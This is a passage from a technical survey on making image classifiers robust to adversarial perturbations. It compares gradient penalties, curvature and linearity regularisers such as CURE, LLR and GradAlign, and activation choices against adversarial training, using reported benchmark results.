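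The slope of a GeLU is 0.87 at an input of 0.5, and lowering the bias by 0.1 reduces it to 0.80. Double backpropagation accounts for this change, so the weight update can use it. In a deep network, each update shifts the inputs of millions of units at once. With ReLUs, the update can therefore change the input gradient in ways that double backpropagation did not account for.

Adversarial training doesn't have this problem because it never differentiates the input gradient. It computes the ordinary loss at a perturbed image, where some units have switched on or off, so the weight update reflects their new state. The first-order equivalence of the two methods requires the derivatives with respect to the weights to also change smoothly with the input, and in a ReLU network they do not.

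The activation function is probably not the whole explanation. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks used ReLUs and still became considerably more robust with a penalty, although the penalty was a squared norm estimated by finite differences and the architecture was different. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training with smooth activations could crash if the early learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step size to each weight. Unsuitable training settings may therefore explain some of the earlier poor results.

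### Equally flat at the image, less flat nearby

The penalised transformer and the adversarially trained one are almost indistinguishable at clean images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the l2 norm of the loss gradient and the size of the largest curvature, averaged over 3,200 ImageNet images:

| Training | Gradient norm | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 |
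| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial | 0.31 | 0.75 |

The penalty acts only on the slope, but it also lowers the curvature by about six orders of magnitude, probably because making the logits less sensitive to the input reduces both.

Neither measurement explains the 4.5-point difference in robust accuracy, which appears only further from the image. The loss, gradient norm and curvature all rise faster in the penalised network along the path of a five-step PGD attack. Its average linear interpolation error between random points within 4/255 is also more than twice as large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network has overfitted to clean images.

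The two networks differ more on images they misclassify. The adversarially trained network has large gradients on most of these images, while the penalised network has small gradients on many. A flat loss around a misclassified image does not improve robust accuracy, so part of the penalty's effect may be wasted.

Penalising the gradient at perturbed images instead of clean ones adds little to adversarial training. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the adversarially trained network for one more epoch with this penalty, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.12% to 56.49% and clean accuracy fell from 77.20% to 76.62%.

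### Aligning the gradient with edges

The input gradients of robust networks look like the image, with large values along the edges of objects. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between the size of the loss gradient at each point and the strength of the edge there was −0.44 in the ordinary transformer and +0.57 in both robust transformers.

To test whether this pattern contributes to robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a transformer to produce it directly. They drew a class at random, favouring those to which the network assigned high probability, and computed the gradient of its logit with respect to the input. The training objective rewarded a high cosine similarity between this gradient and a map of edge strength. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the objective did not penalise the size of the gradient. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack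 at 4/255 and 76.80% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 62% of that achieved by adversarial training.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the result as significant evidence that image-like gradients directly cause robustness. It shows that a network can become fairly robust without an explicit penalty on gradient size, but size could still matter, because the alignment may itself make the loss gradient smaller.

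The objective could cause this because the loss depends on differences between logits. If the gradients of two logits point along the same edge map, with lengths of 10 and 9, the gradient of their difference has length 1. If they were at right angles, its length would be about 13.5. Aligning the logit gradients of the likely classes with one edge map can therefore make the margin much less sensitive, even if each logit remains sensitive.

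Two failed variants are also evidence that concentrating gradients on edges is not enough to make a network robust. The first tried to align the loss gradient itself with the edges, but the similarity never rose above zero. The second aligned the absolute size of the logit gradient with the edges. Training succeeded and the gradients were large in the right places, but their signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the network was not robust.

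### Recent variants

*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) extends alignment to several layers. It trains the loss gradient at each layer to point in the same direction as the layer's values, which at the input is the direction of the image. A perturbation at right angles to the image then has no first-order effect on the loss. The argument covers only such perturbations, so an attacker who can choose any direction still raises the loss by ε‖g‖\* to first order, whichever way the gradient points.

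On CIFAR-10, their network kept 74.57% accuracy under PGD, compared with 24.62% for adversarial training. Under APGD aimed at specific wrong classes, its accuracy fell to 19.35%, compared with 28.04% for adversarial training. Such a large drop from one gradient attack to another suggests masking, although their network was also more accurate under Square Attack, with 57.25% against 27.9%. Under the most damaging attack for each, their network kept 19.35% and adversarial training 21.63%, which is no clear difference. The AutoAttack figures in the same comparison cannot be right for the same perturbation limit. They are above 86% for every network, including an undefended one that APGD, a component of AutoAttack, reduced to 0.12%.

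Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, try to train without input derivatives. They rewrite each ReLU layer as a reflection, which yields one sensitive direction in input space per hidden layer. They compute these directions from the forward pass and the weights, then penalise the network's response along them during training. In a test on MNIST, removing these directions from adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%.

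This penalty takes as much computation as 2.8 steps of PGD. It matched three-step adversarial training against perturbations of up to 2% of the image's l2 norm, and 40-step training up to 1.2%, but did worse against larger ones. These sizes are very small for handwritten digits, where DeepFool needed perturbations averaging about 20% of the norm to fool an undefended network. Like the gradient penalty, this method protects best against small perturbations.

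### The best robust accuracy on ImageNet

The top ImageNet entry in Bunzel's July 2026 survey of the RobustBench leaderboard is a Swin-L transformer with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The model was adversarially trained and then modified with MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in its internal features. The AutoAttack figure may be somewhat too high, because RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model with MeanSparse at 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an adaptive attack.

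The 30 ImageNet models in the survey average 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy, and the penalised Swin-B exceeds both averages. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than any result on the leaderboard, for a model with a billion parameters adversarially trained on a billion images. Much of that model's lead over the penalised Swin-B may come from its size and the additional data, so the 4.5-point gap between the two Swin-B networks is the better measure of what adversarial training adds.

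## Training with a penalty on curvature

Networks trained with a curvature penalty on the loss and without adversarial examples have reached 83% to 93% of the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks. This is good evidence that flattening the loss surface makes networks more robust. It is less clear whether curvature matters separately from slope, because penalizing one tends to reduce both.

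Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network for low curvature and then attacked it, to test whether low curvature causes robustness or is only a side effect of adversarial training. The network should be about as robust as an adversarially trained one if adversarial training works by reducing the curvature of the loss surface, but still easy to fool if low curvature is only a side effect.

### CURE

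CURE (curvature regularisation) starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix H. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with independent standard normal coordinates. CURE approximates each product Hz with a finite difference between two gradients.

Averaging over random directions is wasteful, because only a few eigenvalues are large. Suppose that one of the 3,072 eigenvalues for a CIFAR-10 image is 10 and the rest are zero. Along a random direction of length 1, ‖Hz‖² averages 100/3,072, or about 0.03. Along a direction whose cosine with the top eigenvector is 0.43, the average for the gradient of an ordinary network, it is about 18. CURE therefore uses one direction per image:

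1. Compute the input gradient g at the clean image.
2. Take the sign of each coordinate of g and scale the result to length 1, which gives z.
3. Compute the gradient again at x + hz, where h is a small step.
4. Add a multiple of ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − g‖² to the ordinary loss at the clean image and update the weights.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the sign of the gradient because they tested l-infinity attacks, but the gradient itself gave almost identical results. One-step adversarial training also moves inputs along the sign of the gradient, but the network can lower its training loss by curving the loss surface instead of becoming robust. CURE penalises this curvature.

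The step length determines how far from the image the penalty measures curvature. The paper gives an h of 1.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255, which would move each coordinate by 0.03 brightness levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same h would move each coordinate by about 7 levels, close to the 8 allowed in an attack at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a full FGSM step in their version of CURE.

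Computing the penalty takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong training attack, although the weight update must also differentiate through those passes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE to ordinarily trained networks for 20 passes through CIFAR-10. They then attacked the networks at 8/255 with 20 steps of PGD:

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
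|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On the SVHN house-number dataset, with perturbations of up to 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% robust accuracy, while an earlier paper had reported 33% for adversarial training. Curvature fell as robust accuracy rose during training, and the final eigenvalues closely resembled those of an adversarially trained network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the gap in accuracy comes from effects that a second-order analysis misses, or from poorly chosen settings.

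They also checked for gradient masking. On the WideResNet, raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, which estimates gradients from loss values alone. SPSA was weaker than PGD, so the network's gradients were evidently useful to an attacker.

### LLR

Qin and colleagues replaced CURE's fixed direction with a search. Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) builds on the local linearity measure and the inequality that bounds the rise in loss by this measure plus the change that the gradient predicts. Training works as follows:

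1. Start from a random perturbation δ within the limit ε.
2. Take a few gradient steps that increase |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ|, the error of the straight-line prediction.
3. Add to the ordinary loss λ times this error and μ times the predicted change |g·δ|.
4. Update the weights.

A short search can work better in LLR than in adversarial training. If the loss surface is curved, a training attack with few steps may miss the points where the loss is high, so the training loss stays low even though those points remain. LLR searches directly for the curvature and penalizes it.

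Qin and colleagues compared LLR with their own versions of three other methods on CIFAR-10. All the networks had the same architecture, WideResNet-28-8, and used softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The strongest attack maximised logit differences towards every wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random starts. These are the results at 8/255:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Strongest attack | Drop between attacks |
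|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% | 7.97 points |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% | 2.15 points |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% | 3.13 points |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% | 3.11 points |

Adversarial training appears most robust under the weaker attack but not under the stronger one. Qin and colleagues attribute LLR's smaller drop to a more linear loss surface, which makes extra attack steps less effective. But TRADES has an even smaller drop without an explicit linearity penalty.

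In a deeper network, LLR reached 52.81%, compared with 50.53% for TRADES and 49.79% for adversarial training. The published TRADES model, which has a different architecture, scored 52.58% under the same attack, so LLR's advantage over TRADES may depend on the implementation.

In this retest, the published CURE model scored 37.57%, compared with 41.4% in the original paper, and the published adversarially trained model scored 44.54%. The CURE model's clean accuracy was also lower, at 80.76% instead of the 83.1% reported in the paper for its WideResNet, so the retest and the paper's results may not be for exactly the same network.

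On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 for perturbations of up to 4/255. LLR with two search steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy and 72.7% clean accuracy, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training with 30 steps. LLR took 7 hours on 128 TPU cores, while adversarial training took 36. The test used 1,000 images, which gives each accuracy figure a sampling error of about 1.5 points, too little to explain the difference in robust accuracy. Testing every wrong class would have taken days, so these results come from a weaker attack than the one used on CIFAR-10.

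The advantage disappeared at 16/255, where LLR scored 6.1% and a published adversarially trained model scored 6.3%. LLR also had lower clean accuracy, at 51.2% compared with 64.1%.

LLR's best results were among the strongest in the field in 2019. They are close to the averages for defended models in Bunzel's 2026 survey, although those averages were measured with AutoAttack.

### How much of LLR is adversarial training?

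LLR's penalty includes the loss at a perturbed image, although that loss is not its stated objective. Suppose the loss is 0.2 at the image x and 0.9 at x + δ, and the gradient at x gives a linear estimate of 0.5 for the loss at x + δ. The two penalties are the error in that estimate, 0.4, and the predicted change in loss, 0.3. If the ordinary loss and both penalties have a weight of 1, the total is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9, which equals the loss at the perturbed image.

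On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues gave the ordinary loss a weight of 2, the error a weight of 4 and the predicted change a weight of 3. Whenever the gradient predicts a rise and the true rise is larger, the objective becomes

4ℓ(x + δ) − 2ℓ(x) − g·δ

On ImageNet the weights were 3, 3 and 6, and the same calculation gives 3ℓ(x + δ) + 3g·δ, which is an adversarial loss plus a penalty on the slope. The main difference from adversarial training is the choice of δ, so the ImageNet result is good evidence that LLR works but weak evidence about the effect of penalizing curvature.

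When Qin and colleagues trained networks without the predicted-change term, robust accuracy under the strongest attack used on each dataset fell from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. The linearity term alone thus does about as well as adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but most of LLR's advantage on ImageNet depends on the predicted-change term.

In another experiment without the slope term, they limited both the linearity penalty and adversarial training to two steps. The penalty reached 44.50% robust accuracy, while adversarial training reached 0%. The unusually poor baseline weakens this result as evidence for linearity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 48.43% with two-step adversarial training on a smaller network, using a different step size and learning-rate schedule and evaluating against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

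### Keeping single-step training stable

Other linearity penalties supplement adversarial training and are meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a multiple of

1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

to the loss of FGSM training, where η is random noise within the perturbation limit. The penalty depends on the directions of the two gradients and ignores their lengths. They compared it with two other penalties on a ResNet-18, again under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

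| CIFAR-10 training | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM alone | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM and squared l2 gradient penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM and CURE | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, the gradient penalty, CURE and GradAlign each prevent the collapse. At 16/255, CURE and GradAlign remain stable, but the gradient penalty becomes unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points across runs. Limiting how much the gradient changes therefore helps more than limiting its size when the training step is long.

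Under AutoAttack, GradAlign had a robust accuracy of 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255. FGSM training with a random start scored 42.80% at 8/255. Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training, and it gives no benefit when FGSM training would not collapse anyway. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy under PGD was 30.5% with GradAlign and 30.6% without it.

Making the loss more linear is not the only way to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, concluded from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent it but is not necessary. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) simplified GradAlign step by step until no alignment term remained, and found that adding noisy copies of the images might be enough.

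Li and Yu use a penalty like LLR's in single-step training. Their method, SEAT, takes one step from a random start to increase both the attack loss and the straight-line error, then trains on the perturbed image with a penalty on that error. A variant also stops the training loss from falling below a set level. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| Training | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Total training time |
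|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 46.8% | 44.1% | 99 minutes |
| SEAT | 49.6% | 44.3% | 45 minutes |
| SEAT with a minimum loss | 50.9% | 45.8% | 45 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 43.9% | 43.4% | 9 hours |
| TRADES | 49.0% | 46.4% | 22 hours |

Removing the linearity penalty lowered the best version's AutoAttack score from 45.8% to 42.2%, so the penalty contributes. But SEAT's lead over GradAlign nearly disappears under AutoAttack unless the training loss has a minimum. The comparison with PGD training is too favourable to SEAT, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-trained network of the same type scored 50.04% under the same kind of attack. Li and Yu report 37.9% for PGD training in a separate Square Attack test, below its AutoAttack score of 43.4%. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so the two figures cannot come from the same network under the same settings.

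Such differences in baselines make results from separate papers hard to compare. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) addresses this by testing more than twenty fast methods with the same architectures and training settings and no extra data.

### Since GradAlign

A later penalty, ELLE (2024), avoids differentiating input gradients. It picks two random points near the image and a third point on the line between them, then compares the loss at the third point with the value predicted by linear interpolation between the first two. According to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), GradAlign and ELLE give better robustness at large perturbation limits than methods that only add noise, but need more computation.

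*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) also uses curvature to set the length of the attack step. Single-step training already runs a backward pass at the perturbed image to update the weights, and continuing that pass to the input gives a second input gradient with almost no extra computation. If the loss is quadratic along the attack direction and its slope falls to a fraction r of its initial value over a step of length α, the loss peaks at a distance of α/(1 − r). The peak is therefore at 2α when r is 0.5 and at α/2 when r is −1, in which case the step overshot it.

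SORA keeps a running average of r and shortens later steps when r falls. On CIFAR-10, it almost always used the longest step allowed, which suggests the loss was already close to linear. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, it kept adjusting the step. Its AutoAttack accuracy there was 35.54% at 8/255, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM, a popular noise-based method. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the difference was smaller, with 18.56% for SORA and 15.52% for N-FGSM.

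Teymourian and colleagues report that ELLE also stayed robust on the medical images but needed much more computation or memory. Success on CIFAR-10 therefore does not reliably predict whether a fast method will avoid collapse on other datasets.

### Penalising the steepest nearby slope

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization*, argue that robustness requires low slope but not linearity. They search the neighbourhood of each image for the point with the largest l1 gradient norm and penalise the norm there. This norm is the local Lipschitz constant of the loss, which limits how far the loss can rise. If the neighbourhood shrinks to the image itself, the method becomes the ordinary gradient penalty.

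On MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3, their network scored 96.82% under 40 steps of PGD. TRADES scored 95.71%, LLR 95.63% and adversarial training 95.37%. The differences are small, and LLR used settings chosen for CIFAR-10. All four attacks in the comparison rely on gradients, so the results do not rule out gradient masking.

Xu and colleagues base their claim about linearity on plots around two images, where the loss looks flat but not straight. The two properties are hard to separate, however, because a surface that is flat enough must also be nearly linear. If the slope never exceeds s within a distance ε of the image, the true and predicted changes in loss are each at most εs, so the error of the straight-line prediction is at most 2εs.

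### Low-curvature activations

A network's activation function also affects its curvature. In a network with one hidden layer, the second derivatives of the output with respect to the input are weighted sums of the activation's second derivatives. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) reports on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD, using activations with different maximum second derivatives. This maximum is 2 for LiSHT, 0.8 for GeLU and 0.5 for SiLU. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input was higher in networks with more sharply curved activations.

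Robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls late in training while it keeps rising on the training images, was weaker with low-curvature activations. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255, with the best test result chosen by stopping early:

| Activation | Training images, final | Test images, final | Test images, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
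| ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| GeLU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

The gap between training and test accuracy shrinks mostly because training accuracy falls. SiLU's best test result is lower than ReLU's. On CIFAR-100, SiLU was better than ReLU at the end of training, with 24.29% against 18.81%, but their best results were almost equal.

Singla and colleagues also tested the function x·sigmoid(βx), whose curvature at zero is β/2. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 increased final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images from 45.24% to 50.63%. Lowering an adversarially trained network's curvature further can therefore reduce its robustness, perhaps because the network can no longer fit the training data well enough.

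### Curvature or slope?

CURE is the clearest of these tests, because it trains only on the loss at clean images and never searches for an adversarial example. Its success is hard to explain if flatness is merely a by-product of adversarial training. But its penalty depends on the size of the gradients as well as on how much their direction changes. If the gradients at two points are at right angles and each has length 10, the squared length of their difference is 200. Shrinking both to length 1 reduces it to 2 without changing the angle.

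GradAlign's penalty does not change when the gradients shrink, and without FGSM training it gave no significant robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that it must be combined with some form of adversarial training. This would be expected if a loss must be shallow as well as straight to protect the network. However, the result does not settle how GradAlign compares with CURE, because GradAlign normally compares the gradients at the image and at a random nearby point, and random directions mostly miss the sharpest curvature. When they used CURE without FGSM training, it worked better with the FGSM point than with a random one.

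The same difficulty appears when the penalty acts only on slope. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured ELLE's straight-line error in their ImageNet transformers. Compared with ordinary training, the gradient penalty reduced the average error about 190-fold, and adversarial training reduced it about 430-fold. A cleaner test of curvature's role would reduce curvature while holding the gradient norm and the scale of the logits fixed.
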